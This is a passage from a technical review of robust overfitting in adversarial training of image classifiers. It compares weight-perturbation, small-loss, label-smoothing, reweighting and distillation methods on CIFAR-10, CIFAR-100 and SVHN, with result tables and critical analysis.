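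|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 47.99% / 42.08% | 28.12% / 26.93% | 50.70% / 50.32% |
| CIFAR-10, Wide ResNet | 52.13% / 46.09% | 35.00% / 34.51% | 54.65% / 54.56% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 23.61% / 18.41% | 13.41% / 11.35% | 25.66% / 25.28% |
| SVHN, ResNet-18 | 45.09% / 40.36% | 34.48% / 32.33% | 51.90% / 49.76% |

Weight perturbation nearly eliminated the decline in robustness on CIFAR-10. The final ResNet-18 trained with it was 8.2 points more robust than the final plain one, and 2.3 points more robust than the plain one at its best checkpoint. Clean accuracy at the end of training was almost the same for both models, at 84.77% and 84.72%.

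Loss scaling looked strong under PGD-20 on CIFAR-10, but on CIFAR-100 its accuracy under the same attack was only 20.09%, compared with 28.01% for plain training. Combined with TRADES, it reached a best PGD-20 accuracy of 42.82%, compared with 52.56% for TRADES alone.

The evidence for the theory therefore comes mainly from weight perturbation. AWP, which perturbs weights without singling out small-loss examples, reached 49.94% under AutoAttack at its best checkpoint and 49.69% at its last. Restricting the perturbation to small-loss examples adds 0.76 points at the best checkpoint and 0.63 at the last, so most of the improvement over plain training comes from weight perturbation itself.

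Yu and colleagues varied ℓ_min between 0 and 3.0 on CIFAR-10. Higher values consistently reduced the drop in robustness from the best to the last checkpoint. However, robustness itself improved only up to an ℓ_min of about 1.5 and then declined, and training sometimes collapsed at higher values. They conclude that raising losses is harmful in itself and helps only where it prevents overfitting.

### Making small losses smaller

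As a further check, Yu and colleagues lowered the losses of small-loss examples instead of raising them. In one version they divided the losses by the scaling factor, and in the other they moved the parameters in the opposite direction, −v. Neither stopped the overfitting, and both made the network less robust than plain adversarial training did. They take this as confirmation that small losses cause the overfitting.

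The result for the version that divides by the factor is harder to interpret. Dividing gives small-loss examples less weight in the update, as the table of the six images shows, so it is a milder form of removing them. If training on these examples caused the overfitting, reducing their weight should have helped, as removing them apparently did.

One way to resolve the conflict is to compare how far each method lets the losses fall. Removal stops training on an image once its loss reaches the boundary. Lowering the image's weight only slows the fitting, so over many epochs its loss can still fall well below the boundary. If this explanation is right, robust overfitting depends on how closely the network eventually fits its training images, and the examples with small losses at a given step matter mainly because the network is about to fit them too closely. Perturbing the network's weights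 is consistent with this explanation, since it makes a close fit harder without reducing any example's weight in the loss.

### Which examples need the weight perturbation

Yu, Han and colleagues (2022) tested the role of loss more directly in *Robust Weight Perturbation for Adversarial Training*. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with adversarial weight perturbation (AWP), but in each run they computed the perturbation only from examples whose loss fell in a chosen range. Small-loss examples alone were enough to eliminate robust overfitting, while using only large-loss examples failed to suppress it and made the network less robust.

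A perturbation that obstructs fitting can only help with examples the network is fitting. Large-loss examples are by definition not yet among them, so we would expect this result whether the examples that later cause robust overfitting are easy or hard. The result does show that the intervention has to act on examples after their losses have become small.

The method built on this finding, robust weight perturbation (RWP), uses a loss boundary of 1.7 on CIFAR-10. It perturbs the weights in up to ten steps, each time using only the examples whose losses are still below the boundary, and stops early if none remain. It then computes the update for the whole batch at the perturbed weights and removes the perturbation. The perturbation therefore also affects the updates from large-loss examples, although they are not used to choose it.

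On a Wide ResNet, the advantage of RWP over AWP was much larger under PGD-20 than under AutoAttack. These are the accuracies at the best checkpoint:

| Method | Clean | PGD-20 | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain adversarial training | 86.52% | 55.47% | 52.18% |
| AWP | 85.67% | 58.57% | 53.63% |
| RWP | 86.86% | 62.87% | 54.61% |

RWP gained 4.3 points over AWP under PGD-20 and about 1.0 under AutoAttack. Combined with TRADES, it gained 1.9 points under AutoAttack, from 55.32% to 57.20%. Limiting the perturbation to small-loss examples thus appears to help modestly, though part of the benefit may come from perturbing less overall. AWP with too large a perturbation lowered the best robust accuracy, which Yu and colleagues attribute to the network using capacity to resist changes to its weights.

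### Images or perturbations

A small-loss adversarial example consists of an image and a perturbation, and either could be the harmful part. In *On the Onset of Robust Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2023, revised 2024), Yu, Shi and colleagues tried to separate the two. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 normally until epoch 100, then continued with three separate runs. The first changed nothing, the second dropped the small-loss examples entirely, and the third removed only their perturbations, so the network trained on the clean images. The revised version defines "small" as a loss below 1.7.

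Dropping the examples entirely greatly reduced the overfitting, but dropping only their perturbations left it severe. All three runs are identical up to epoch 100. This avoids a weakness of the earlier experiment, in which small-loss and large-loss examples were removed from the training set at different times. Yu and colleagues conclude that the images, not the perturbations, cause robust overfitting.

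The third run may have lost robustness simply because it switched to clean images for a large part of its data, and training on clean images does not teach robustness. Results from the same work suggest that this happens. When the budget for small-loss examples was zero throughout training, the final network reached 36.61% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 41.42% at the usual budget of 8/255. The decline may therefore combine robust overfitting with the effect of weaker attacks, and the experiment can't separate the two effects.

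### The proposed cycle of degrading features

Yu and colleagues explain how images could cause overfitting in terms of the features that the network learns. They call a feature robust if it still indicates the correct label under attack. A feature's robustness depends partly on how well the network handles the images in question, and the gap between the network's performance on training images and on new ones widens as training continues. Some features then withstand attacks on training images but not on test images.

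The proposed cycle starts with the gap between the network's performance on training images and on test images. Features that are robust only on the training images still reduce the training loss, so the network learns them. This improves its performance on the training images but not on new ones, which widens the gap and produces more such features. Robust overfitting begins when these features dominate what the network learns. Small-loss examples contribute most because the gap is largest for them.

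The cycle could also explain why robust overfitting first increases with the perturbation budget and then decreases. A larger budget makes more features fragile, so more features can be robust only in training. But at a very large budget, the network can't fit even the training images well, so the difference stays small.

In the revised version, Yu and colleagues tried to induce the cycle early. From epoch 25 or 75 until epoch 100, they shifted the training images by up to 8/255 in the direction opposite to the attack, which should make the images easier to classify. Test robustness deteriorated. Random noise of the same size did not have this effect, so the direction of the shift mattered. When they increased the shift gradually, test robustness declined much as it does in robust overfitting. But the shift also cancels part of the attack, so the network may again have lost robustness because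 it trained on weaker attacks.

The account can also explain too many different results. Yu and colleagues point out that some methods reduce overfitting by giving small-loss examples less weight, while MLCAT reduces it by raising their losses. They say the first approach works because lower weights limit the influence of the harmful features, and MLCAT works because higher losses prevent these features from forming. Without a separate way to measure the features, it is hard to know what result would count against the theory.

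*Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* proposes a more specific mechanism that can be measured. Some features are shared by several classes, such as wheels, which both cars and trucks have. While the loss on a car is large, recognising wheels helps reduce it by ruling out the eight other classes. Once the loss is small, wheels make it harder to reduce further, because they also raise the score for "truck". The network then relies less on wheels and more on features found only in cars, and loses information that would have helped it under attack.

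To test this, the paper measures how much the network relies on the same features when it classifies attacked images from different classes. In a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, this overlap between classes grew until the best checkpoint, at epoch 108, and had decreased considerably by the end of training. In one example, only the best checkpoint correctly classified an attacked image of a car. It relied on the whole car, including the wheels, while the last checkpoint relied only on the roof. These observations are correlational, but they suggest why reducing an already small loss could harm robustness on new images. The mechanism would apply to any image whose loss becomes small enough, whether it started out easy or hard.

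### Two methods built on the cycle

Yu and colleagues derived two methods from the feature account, mainly to test it. The attack-strength method uses a larger budget for small-loss examples to destroy features that are robust only in training. The table shows results for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, tested at the usual budget of 8/255.

| Training budget for small-loss examples | Clean, last | PGD-20, best / last | AutoAttack, best / last |
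|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 86.71% | 50.75% / 41.30% | 45.17% / 36.61% |
| 8/255 (plain) | 83.87% | 51.96% / 43.56% | 47.74% / 41.42% |
| 12/255 | 80.85% | 54.80% / 49.99% | 48.59% / 45.36% |
| 16/255 | 76.84% | 56.35% / 53.20% | 49.11% / 46.24% |
| 24/255 | 72.71% | 54.71% / 52.54% | 46.86% / 44.63% |

Stronger attacks on small-loss examples did reduce the overfitting, which supports the idea that the usual attack becomes too weak for these examples. Yu and colleagues report almost no overfitting at budgets above about 16/255, but robust accuracy under AutoAttack still fell by 2.9 points at 16/255 and by 2.2 points at 24/255. The method also lowered clean accuracy by about seven points at 16/255.

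The data-augmentation method limits the share of small-loss examples in each batch. If there are too many, it applies random mixtures of distortions to their images until enough of them have larger losses. A limit of 60% raised final AutoAttack accuracy from 41.61% to 44.44%. A limit of 20% raised final PGD-20 accuracy further, to 52.53%, but lowered the best AutoAttack accuracy from 47.77% to 45.18%. Because the distortions are random, the method may need many attempts per batch. One epoch took about 1,223 seconds, compared with 262 for the attack-strength method on the same type of graphics card.

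Neither method matches MLCAT with weight perturbation, whose final network reached 50.46% accuracy under AutoAttack in the same study. Adding stronger attacks to MLCAT raised this only to 50.68%. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that better algorithms may exist and present the two methods as support for their explanation.

### The robust shortcut

Li and Spratling (2025), in *Robust shortcut and disordered robustness*, object to methods such as RWP because these add regularisation to the examples that need it least. They measure the adversarial vulnerability of an image by how much the attack raises its loss:

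$$\mathrm{AV}_i=\ell\big(f_\theta(x_i+\delta_i),y_i\big)-\ell\big(f_\theta(x_i),y_i\big).$$

Adversarial training minimises an average, so it can lower that average while making some images more vulnerable. If two images each have a vulnerability of 0.5, changing these to 0.1 and 0.8 lowers the total from 1.0 to 0.9, although one image is now much easier to attack. Li and Spratling call this the robust shortcut. In a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, vulnerability became more uneven during training. Average vulnerability rose for the most vulnerable tenth of the training images and fell below zero for the least vulnerable tenth, meaning the attack made those images slightly easier to classify.

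Part of this evidence supports Yu and colleagues' view that the attack stops being a challenge for many images. At the best checkpoint, about half of the training images withstood an attack with twice the usual budget. For about 14% of the images, no perturbation in the direction of the attack, however large, changed the prediction.

Li and Spratling instead argue that methods should concentrate on vulnerable images. They continued training an adversarially trained network for ten epochs, penalizing changes in its scores under attack for the most vulnerable tenth of each batch. Robust test accuracy under 50-step PGD was 55.95%, compared with 51.78% for plain adversarial training, and the share of training images with a vulnerability of 1 or more fell from 12.38% to 0.14%. They take this as evidence that overfitting comes from neglecting vulnerable images.

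Vulnerability and adversarial loss are related but different. Because the clean loss can't be negative, an image's vulnerability never exceeds its adversarial loss, so an image with a very small adversarial loss can't be highly vulnerable. But an image with a large adversarial loss can have a low vulnerability, such as 0.1 when the clean loss is 2.5 and the adversarial loss is 2.6. With an adversarial-loss boundary of 1.5, an image with a vulnerability of 1.2 can also count as small-loss, so the two groups target partly overlapping examples.

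The link between uneven vulnerability and overfitting is also weak. Li and Spratling's full method combines AWP with a penalty that is stronger for more vulnerable images. On a Wide ResNet, the weakest penalty they tried cut the drop between the best and last checkpoints from 5.20 points to 0.98, while the standard deviation of vulnerability fell only from 0.322 to 0.293. Vulnerability stayed almost as uneven as before, so AWP may explain why most of the overfitting disappeared.

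With the strongest penalty, the method reached 56.54% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 54.61% for RWP on the same architecture. The two methods differ in much more than which images they target, so the gap may not come from targeting vulnerable images instead of small-loss ones. In a separate experiment, Li and Spratling continued training an existing network. Robust accuracy was 56.20% when they applied their penalty equally to all images and 56.46% when they weighted it towards vulnerable ones. This is a gain of 0.26 points, and results varied by 0.14 to 0.19 points between runs.

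## Keeping hard examples but changing their labels, weights or attacks

Adversarial training teaches a network to assign every attacked image a probability of 1 for its labelled class and 0 for all others. Some researchers attribute robust overfitting to this target, or to the strength of the attack, rather than to the hard images. They keep these images but change their labels, their attacks or the weight given to their attacked copies. Several of these methods outperform removing the hard images in direct comparisons, but most also change how the network trains on easy images, so it is difficult to tell how much of the improvement comes from the hard ones.

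### Fully certain labels on attacked images

*Exploring Memorization in Adversarial Training* attributes robust overfitting to the memorisation of one-hot labels, which treat one class as certain. Such a label can be right for the original image but inappropriate for the attacked one, because a network should be unsure about an image that is near a decision boundary after the worst perturbation the budget allows.

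The gradient of the cross-entropy makes the problem concrete. For a predicted distribution p, a target t and a score z_k for each class k,

$$\ell=-\sum_k t_k\log p_k,\qquad \frac{\partial \ell}{\partial z_k}=p_k-t_k .$$

The gradient of the loss with respect to the scores is zero only when the prediction equals the target. The prediction never exactly matches a one-hot label, so the network can always lower its loss by becoming more certain. If the target is instead 60% cat and 40% dog, the gradient reaches zero when the network predicts 60% cat and reverses if it predicts more.

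The paper's evidence is that networks agree about which images are hard, and that robust overfitting does not occur at small perturbation budgets, where one-hot labels should suit attacked images better. Neither finding shows that the labels are the cause. Yu and colleagues took the lack of overfitting at small budgets as a clue that small-loss examples were responsible.

In a further experiment, a Wide ResNet trained with TRADES on CIFAR-10 reached nearly 100% robust accuracy on its training images, even though their labels were completely random. The network therefore has enough capacity to memorise attacked images with meaningless labels. Plain adversarial training failed to converge on the random labels, which the paper attributes to unstable gradients, but it converged once the loss on clean images dominated the early epochs.

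*Label Noise in Adversarial Training* (2021) treats the mismatch between an attacked image and its label as label noise. The attack changes the image's true label distribution, but training keeps the old label. Suppose 95 of 100 people would call a clean image a cat, but only 70 would after the attack. The training label remains 100% cat. The paper relabels adversarial examples with a corrected version of the model's predicted probabilities and reports that this mitigates robust overfitting. It also describes robust overfitting as the early part of a double descent, in which test error falls, rises and then falls again as training continues.

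Label noise seems to harm robustness more than ordinary accuracy. *How benign is benign overfitting?* (2020) found that as the share of randomly labelled training images grew, error under a PGD attack rose sharply, while clean test error rose much more slowly. Those labels were wrong in the dataset itself, so the result supports the label-noise account of adversarial training only by analogy.

### Targets from the network's own predictions

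Self-adaptive training, which Huang, Zhang and Zhang introduced in 2020, replaces fixed labels with targets that follow the network's predictions. Liu and colleagues used it to train a ResNet-18, starting after 90 epochs. On hard training images, the network's predictions matched the adaptive targets much more often than the original labels, but the difference was small on easy images. The method also gave hard images much smaller weights in the loss, so its success can't be credited to the labels alone.

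*Exploring Memorization in Adversarial Training* instead keeps the one-hot label and adds a penalty, using a technique called temporal ensembling. After each epoch it updates a running average q_i of the network's predictions f(x_i) on the clean image, and it then trains on

$$\ell\big(f(x_i+\delta_i),y_i\big)+w\,\big\|f(x_i+\delta_i)-\hat q_i\big\|_2^2,\qquad q_i\leftarrow 0.9\,q_i+0.1\,f(x_i),$$

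where f gives class probabilities, q̂_i is the average rescaled to sum to 1, and w rises gradually to 30. The penalty is large when the network suddenly becomes certain about an image it used to be unsure of.

The paper also adapted co-teaching to adversarial training, which allows a direct comparison between selecting images and changing their targets. In co-teaching, two networks choose small-loss examples for each other. The table gives the accuracy of a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack.

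| Method | Best | Last |
|---|---|---|
| Plain adversarial training | 47.74% | 41.84% |
| Label smoothing | 49.02% | 44.39% |
| Co-teaching (small-loss selection) | 49.60% | 48.49% |
| Temporal ensembling | 50.59% | 49.62% |
| Self-adaptive training | 50.21% | 49.73% |
| Distillation with weight averaging | 50.42% | 49.83% |

Label smoothing moves the same small amount of probability from the labelled class to the others for every image. The last method trains the network on another network's predictions and averages its parameters over the course of training.

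Small-loss selection worked here, since its final network was 0.75 points more robust than the best checkpoint of plain training. But the three methods at the bottom of the table, which kept every image, ended another 1.1 to 1.3 points higher. The paper attributes this gap to the training data that selection discards. Uniform label smoothing raised peak robustness, but robustness still fell 4.6 points from that peak, so softening all the labels equally is evidently not enough to prevent robust overfitting.

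### Smoothing labels in proportion to difficulty

Lee and colleagues concentrate the smoothing on hard images. Their difficulty-proportional label smoothing gives the labelled class of image i the probability

$$\lambda_i=1-(1-\lambda)\,s_i,$$

and divides the remaining 1 − λ_i equally among the other classes. The difficulty s_i is the image's accumulated 0-1 loss, rescaled so that the easiest image has 0 and the hardest has 1. The constant λ is the label probability for the hardest image. With ten classes and λ = 0.6, the easiest image keeps its one-hot label, an image with s_i = 0.5 gets 80% for its class and 2.2% for each other class, and the hardest gets 60% and 4.4%.

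The method accumulates the scores from errors on clean images during the first 90 epochs, then smooths the labels for the rest of the run, so it needs no separate run for scoring.

Lee and colleagues compared it with removing the hardest tenth of the images and with uniform smoothing of the same average strength. They measured robust accuracy under A³ for a Wide ResNet trained with plain adversarial training.

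| Dataset | Unchanged | Hardest 10% removed | Uniform smoothing | Proportional smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 51.80% | 52.56% | 51.99% | 54.03% |
| CIFAR-100 | 27.36% | 28.05% | 27.67% | 29.33% |
| SVHN | 35.20% | 40.87% | 38.44% | 42.01% |
| STL-10 | 33.12% | 33.15% | 32.05% | 34.75% |

Proportional smoothing also ranked first on all four datasets with TRADES. Because uniform smoothing had the same total strength, the advantage must come from how the method distributes the smoothing across images. On CIFAR-10, clean accuracy with proportional smoothing was 87.13%, almost the same as without smoothing, whereas removal lowered it to 86.44%.

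Removal compares better with proportional smoothing than it appears to in the table. In their earlier experiment, removing the hardest fifth of CIFAR-10 gave 53.36%, only 0.67 points below proportional smoothing, though it lowered clean accuracy much more. Three other difficulty scores gave between 52.73% and 53.38%, so more than a quarter of smoothing's 2.23-point gain depends on using 0-1 loss as the score.

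Reduced robust overfitting may not fully explain the gain from proportional smoothing. At a budget of 2/255, where robust overfitting is usually slight, smoothing still raised robust accuracy from 83.04% to 84.51%. On SVHN, the smoothed network's robust accuracy was 76.53% under ordinary PGD, about 34 points higher than under A³, so PGD is an unreliable measure of how much robustness smoothing adds.

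In a separate comparison over 200 epochs, proportional smoothing reached 53.98% accuracy under the A³ attack, compared with 52.94% for self-adaptive training and 52.84% for temporal ensembling. Also averaging the network's parameters over training raised accuracy to 55.91%. This gain was almost as large as the gain from smoothing, although parameter averaging treats all images alike.

### Weaker attacks on harder images

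Another option is to keep the label and weaken the attack until the label fits. In 2019, Balaji and colleagues proposed instance-adaptive adversarial training, which adjusts the perturbation budget ε for each training image. Liu and colleagues ran it on CIFAR-10 and reported that hard images received smaller budgets. They also found a correlation of 0.884 between an image's difficulty score and its budget. The positive correlation is consistent with smaller budgets for hard images only if higher plotted scores mean easier images, which is the reverse of their formula but matches the scores on the paper's sample images.

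The correlation shows that the method attacks hard images more gently, not that this is why it reduces overfitting. Ge, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Advancing Example Exploitation Can Alleviate Critical Challenges in Adversarial Training*, changed attack strength by difficulty on purpose. They score each image by a running average of the probability that the network gives its correct class under attack:

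$$c_i^{(t)}=\alpha\,c_i^{(t-1)}+(1-\alpha)\,p_{y_i}(x_i+\delta_i).$$

The constant α sets how slowly the score changes. In single-step training, the method ranks the images by this score and gives them attack step sizes that rise evenly from the hardest image to the easiest. With only one step, the step size also sets the perturbation size, so it acts as a budget.

On CIFAR-10, using weaker attacks on hard images and stronger attacks on easy ones prevented catastrophic overfitting, a sudden collapse in robustness, throughout 100 epochs. Compared with the unmodified method's best checkpoint before its collapse, clean accuracy rose from 76.13% to 89.22%, while accuracy under AutoAttack fell from 38.94% to 37.27%. Modifying GradAlign, a single-step method designed to avoid the collapse, raised AutoAttack accuracy from 38.41% to 40.58% and barely changed clean accuracy. Either the weaker attacks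 or the stronger ones could be responsible for these results.

### Separating the label from the attack

Ge and colleagues also used the TRADES loss, which has one term for fitting an image's label and another for keeping the prediction steady under attack, to separate the effects of these two goals. From epoch 50, when the learning rate dropped, they changed the weight of one term at a time for either the hardest or the easiest 30% of the training images.

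| Change | On the hardest 30% | On the easiest 30% |
|---|---|---|
| More weight on the label | Higher clean accuracy, severe robust overfitting | Little effect |
| Less weight on the label | Less robust overfitting, much lower clean accuracy | Little effect |
| Less weight on steadiness | Clean accuracy rises at a small cost in robustness | A worse exchange |
| More weight on steadiness | A worse exchange | Robustness rises at a small cost in clean accuracy |

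The first two rows are probably the best evidence that the labels of hard images matter, because the pressure to fit the labels changed while the images and the steadiness penalty stayed the same. They also show that hard images carry useful information, since fitting their labels less closely hurt clean accuracy. However, the label term in TRADES applies to the clean image. In plain adversarial training, a single loss term makes the network both fit the label and resist the attack, so the two can't be varied separately.

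Ge and colleagues turned the last two rows into a training method, with a steadiness weight that rises from 1 for the hardest image to a maximum for the easiest. Raising the maximum from 10 to 20 further reduced the late decline in accuracy under PGD-20. Since the weight for the hardest image stayed at 1, increasing the weight on easier images evidently helps too. Yu and colleagues got a similar result by using stronger attacks on small-loss examples, although they started from the opposite diagnosis.

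### Weights from typicality

Zhang, Hong and Zhao (2023), in *Memorization Weights for Instance Reweighting in Adversarial Training*, give unusual images less weight when attacked and more weight when clean. Their method learns a codebook of 2,048 prototypes in the space of the network's last hidden layer. An image at distance d from its nearest prototype gets the weights

$$w^-=e^{-d/10}\ \text{for the attacked copy},\qquad w^+=e^{d/10}\ \text{for the clean copy}.$$

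For plain adversarial training, the loss combines 20% of the weighted clean loss with 80% of the weighted adversarial loss. The clean copy of an image has 27% of the image's total weight if both copies are at distance 2, and 65% if both are at distance 10. The network therefore still learns from unusual images, but mostly from their clean copies.

On CIFAR-10, the PGD-20 accuracy of a ResNet-18 trained this way fell only from 55.07% at its best checkpoint to 54.61% at its last, while with plain training it fell from 52.81% to 45.30%. With a Wide ResNet, the weights raised the best AutoAttack accuracy from 52.51% to 53.92%. Part of that gain may come from adding a clean loss, which plain training lacks. TRADES already has a clean loss, and its accuracy improved more, from 53.00% to 55.60%. Weighting schemes that favour vulnerable images did worse under AutoAttack than no weighting.

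The weights may not measure typicality, because Zhang and colleagues update the codebook using only images that the network misclassifies, whether clean or attacked. An image may then lie close to a prototype because it resembles images that the network often misclassifies.

### Weights against adaptive targets

A simpler method weights each example by the probability the model assigns to the correct class. This is the smooth form of small-loss selection with c = 1, so Liu and colleagues tested selection itself when they compared this weighting with adaptive targets in fast adversarial training.

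They started from a method by Zheng and colleagues that stores each image's perturbation and improves it by a single PGD step in the next epoch. One version weights each image by the probability p_y of its correct class under attack. The other replaces its label with the target

$$t_i=\beta\,y_i+(1-\beta)\,\tilde t_i,\qquad \tilde t_i\leftarrow\rho\,\tilde t_i+(1-\rho)\,p(x_i+\delta_i),$$

where y_i is the one-hot label, t̃_i is a running average of predictions under attack, ρ sets how slowly the average changes, and β is the share of the original label. All three networks in the table are Wide ResNets trained on CIFAR-10 for 38 epochs.

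| Method | AutoAttack accuracy |
|---|---|
| Baseline (Zheng and colleagues) | 44.48% |
| Weighting by correct-class probability | 46.15% |
| Adaptive targets | 51.17% |

The strongest competing fast method reached 51.12% and used more than four times as much computation. Weighting added 1.67 points and adaptive targets added 6.69. Only the gain from weighting is evidence for selection, because adaptive targets apply to every image and need no weights.

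Weighting is the weaker remedy, probably because it delays memorisation but still trains the network towards complete certainty. Suppose the network gives the correct class of a hard image a probability of 20%. In plain training, the gradient on that class's score has a size of 0.8. Weighting the loss by this probability reduces the gradient to 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16, before the weights are rescaled across the batch. Once the probability reaches 60%, the weighted gradient is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24, so it has grown as the network began to fit the image.

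Adaptive targets slow the fitting more evenly. When the running average has caught up with the current prediction, the gradient p − t becomes β(p − y). With β = 0.1, the gradient is a tenth of its usual size for both easy and hard images. Much of the benefit may therefore come from slowing the approach to certainty on all images. Liu and colleagues found that the gap between training and test robustness shrank as β decreased, which fits this explanation. Their comparison does not include uniform label smoothing, which would help to show whether hard images matter especially. The baseline figure also comes from RobustBench, a public leaderboard, rather than a matched run.

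Changing the targets helped much less when networks that were already robust were fine-tuned with additional data. Here the second method added a penalty that pulls the prediction on an attacked image towards the prediction on its clean copy. For hard images, which the network usually gets wrong both clean and attacked, the clean prediction is an easier target than the label. The figures are again AutoAttack accuracies, for a Wide ResNet on CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-18 on SVHN.

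| Fine-tuning | CIFAR-10, 1 epoch | CIFAR-10, 5 epochs | SVHN, 1 epoch | SVHN, 5 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 54.11% | 55.49% | 70.81% | 72.18% |
| Weighting | 54.69% | 56.41% | 70.83% | 72.72% |
| Clean-prediction penalty | 54.73% | 56.55% | 72.29% | 73.17% |
| Both | 54.69% | 56.99% | 72.53% | 73.35% |

Before fine-tuning, the networks scored 52.01% on CIFAR-10 and 67.77% on SVHN. Most of the improvement therefore came from the additional data. Weighting alone added at most 0.92 points, and almost nothing after one epoch on SVHN.

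### Teachers that are unsure about hard images

In adversarial distillation, a teacher's uncertainty can soften the student's targets for hard images. Lee and Chung began by identifying the images that a given architecture cannot learn robustly. They trained 60 networks, ten from different random starts with each of six methods, and used each network's best checkpoint. They called a training image unlearnable if all 60 networks misclassified it under attack. For a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, 5,217 of the 50,000 training images were unlearnable.

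They then built training sets in which unlearnable images replaced up to 20% of the learnable ones. Robustness declined more as the share grew, both in plain adversarial training and with a teacher that was confident about the unlearnable images. With a teacher that was uncertain about them, test robustness stayed stable even at 20%.

The contrast also held with five distillation methods. Lee and Chung measured a teacher's uncertainty by the entropy of its predictions on the unlearnable images. Entropy is 0 for a completely certain prediction and about 2.3 for equal probabilities across ten classes. The table gives averages over the five methods.

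| Teacher's entropy | Student's clean accuracy | Student's final AutoAttack accuracy | Drop from best to last |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.059 | 84.33% | 40.68% | 7.23 |
| 1.882 | 85.10% | 50.59% | 0.53 |

The confident teacher was the more robust of the two, with 66.10% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with less than 58% for the other. The results therefore can't be explained simply by better teachers making better students. But the teachers also differ in other ways, and one that is unsure about unlearnable images may be less certain about all images. Softening a single teacher's predictions on only the unlearnable images would isolate the effect of those predictions.

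Lee and Chung explain the result with a two-layer network that cannot represent the robust feature of some training images. Once the network has learned the other images, most of the remaining gradient comes from the ones it cannot represent. If their targets are confident, the network can fit them only by memorising random noise in each image, and an attacker can then exploit its sensitivity to noise in new images. If the teacher gives every class equal probability on these images, the gradients do not build up in one direction and the noise has little influence.

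This fills a gap in Lee and colleagues' memorisation model, where an attacker could not exploit memorised features in ordinary images. However, it relies on the convenient assumption that attacks during training can change only the part of the image that contains the robust feature, while attacks at test time can also change the noise. Training therefore never discourages the network from relying on noise.

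The uncertain teacher's success is also weaker support for keeping hard images than it appears. The student's robust accuracy on its training set levelled off below 100%, and Lee and Chung conclude that it had learned to ignore the unlearnable images. For those images, a soft label may work much like removal. But the set of unlearnable images depends on the network. The small MobileNet-V2 had 8,979, while a large Wide ResNet had only 1,559. Removing every image that the small network can't learn would therefore deprive the large one of thousands of images it could learn from.

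## Whether the two sides are describing the same examples

An image can be both "hard" and "small-loss" because the papers measure the two differently. Liu and colleagues, Dong and colleagues, and Lee and colleagues rank an image by its record over a whole training run, while Yu and colleagues sort it by its adversarial loss at the current step. Once a network memorises a hard image, its loss is small, but its record still places it among the hardest. The two sides may therefore be blaming some of the same images for robust overfitting.

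### One image under two descriptions

The table gives invented adversarial losses for three images. The learning rate drops at epoch 100, and a loss below 1.5 counts as small.

| Epoch | Easy image | Medium image | Hard image |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.3 | 2.1 | 2.6 |
| 50 | 0.6 | 1.8 | 2.8 |
| 99 | 0.5 | 1.7 | 2.7 |
| 110 | 0.2 | 1.1 | 2.0 |
| 150 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| 200 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| Average of the six | 0.47 | 1.28 | 2.00 |

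Just before the cut, only the easy image is small-loss. The medium image becomes small-loss by epoch 110 and the hard one by epoch 150, yet the averages still rank the three in the same order. Researchers who follow the records and those who follow current losses are watching the same process. The first group will notice that the hard image's loss falls by 2.0 after the cut and the easy image's by only 0.4, while the second will notice that more and more images drop below 1.5.

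This reconciliation is an inference, and the researchers present the two views as opposed. Yu and colleagues contrast their result with the claim that large-loss examples cause robust overfitting, and *Boundary Adversarial Examples Against Adversarial Overfitting* (Hameed and Buesser, 2022) calls the explanations conflicting. But Yu and colleagues traced most of the overfitting to images whose losses became small only after the cut, which is when Liu and colleagues saw the hardest group's loss fall fastest. Liu and colleagues come close to reconciling the two views when they describe all training losses as near zero late in training.

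The two-layer model of Lee and Chung produces the same sequence. The network learns the robust feature by a time T₀ and memorises noise in at least one unlearnable image by a time T₁. Ignoring logarithmic factors, their formulas give

$$\frac{T_1}{T_0}\approx\frac{N\alpha^3}{\sigma_n^3 d^{3/2}},$$

where N is the number of training images, α the strength of the robust feature, σ_n the size of the noise and d the dimension. Their assumptions about α keep this ratio at about 1 or above, so memorisation does not come first. Until then, an unlearnable image has a large loss, and memorising it is what makes the loss fall.

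### How far the losses shift

Hameed and Buesser counted the CIFAR-10 training images that a ResNet-18 fits closely, with an adversarial loss below 0.5 (a probability above 61% for the correct class). In plain adversarial training, the share of such images rose to more than 40% of the training set after the learning rate dropped. With MLCAT's weight perturbation, which makes small-loss examples harder to fit, the share was about 20% at epoch 200. Hameed and Buesser also tested temporal ensembling, which penalises the model for suddenly becoming certain about an image.

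| Method | Images with loss below 0.5, late in training | AutoAttack, best | AutoAttack, last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain adversarial training | Over 40% | 48.04% | 42.64% |
| Temporal ensembling | Between the other two | 49.99% | 48.95% |
| MLCAT, weight perturbation | About 20% | 50.43% | 49.96% |

Networks that fitted fewer images closely were more robust at the end. Adding a loss on clean images to either remedy raised the share of closely fitted images and lowered robust accuracy. This is a correlation across a few methods that differ in other ways, but it fits the idea that close fitting causes the loss of robustness.

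The shares do not show which images moved, but Lee and Chung's counts help a little. At their best checkpoints, ten ResNet-18s with plain adversarial training all misclassified the same 8,360 of the 50,000 training images under attack, and all correctly classified another 25,927. A misclassified image has a probability of at most 50% for its correct class, so its loss is at least 0.69. Any of the 8,360 with a loss below 0.5 at the end of training must therefore have fallen below that level after the best checkpoint.

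Many of the hard images may never reach a small loss. If the final share of small-loss images is not far above 40%, more than half of the training images still have losses above 0.5, which does not fit Liu and colleagues' description of all losses as near zero. In a ResNet-18, the images that become small-loss late may be mostly of medium difficulty, like the 15,713 that some of Lee and Chung's ten networks classified correctly and others did not. Lee and colleagues used a larger network, which fitted even the 5,000 hardest images. The reconciliation is therefore more plausible for the very hardest images in large networks than in small ones.

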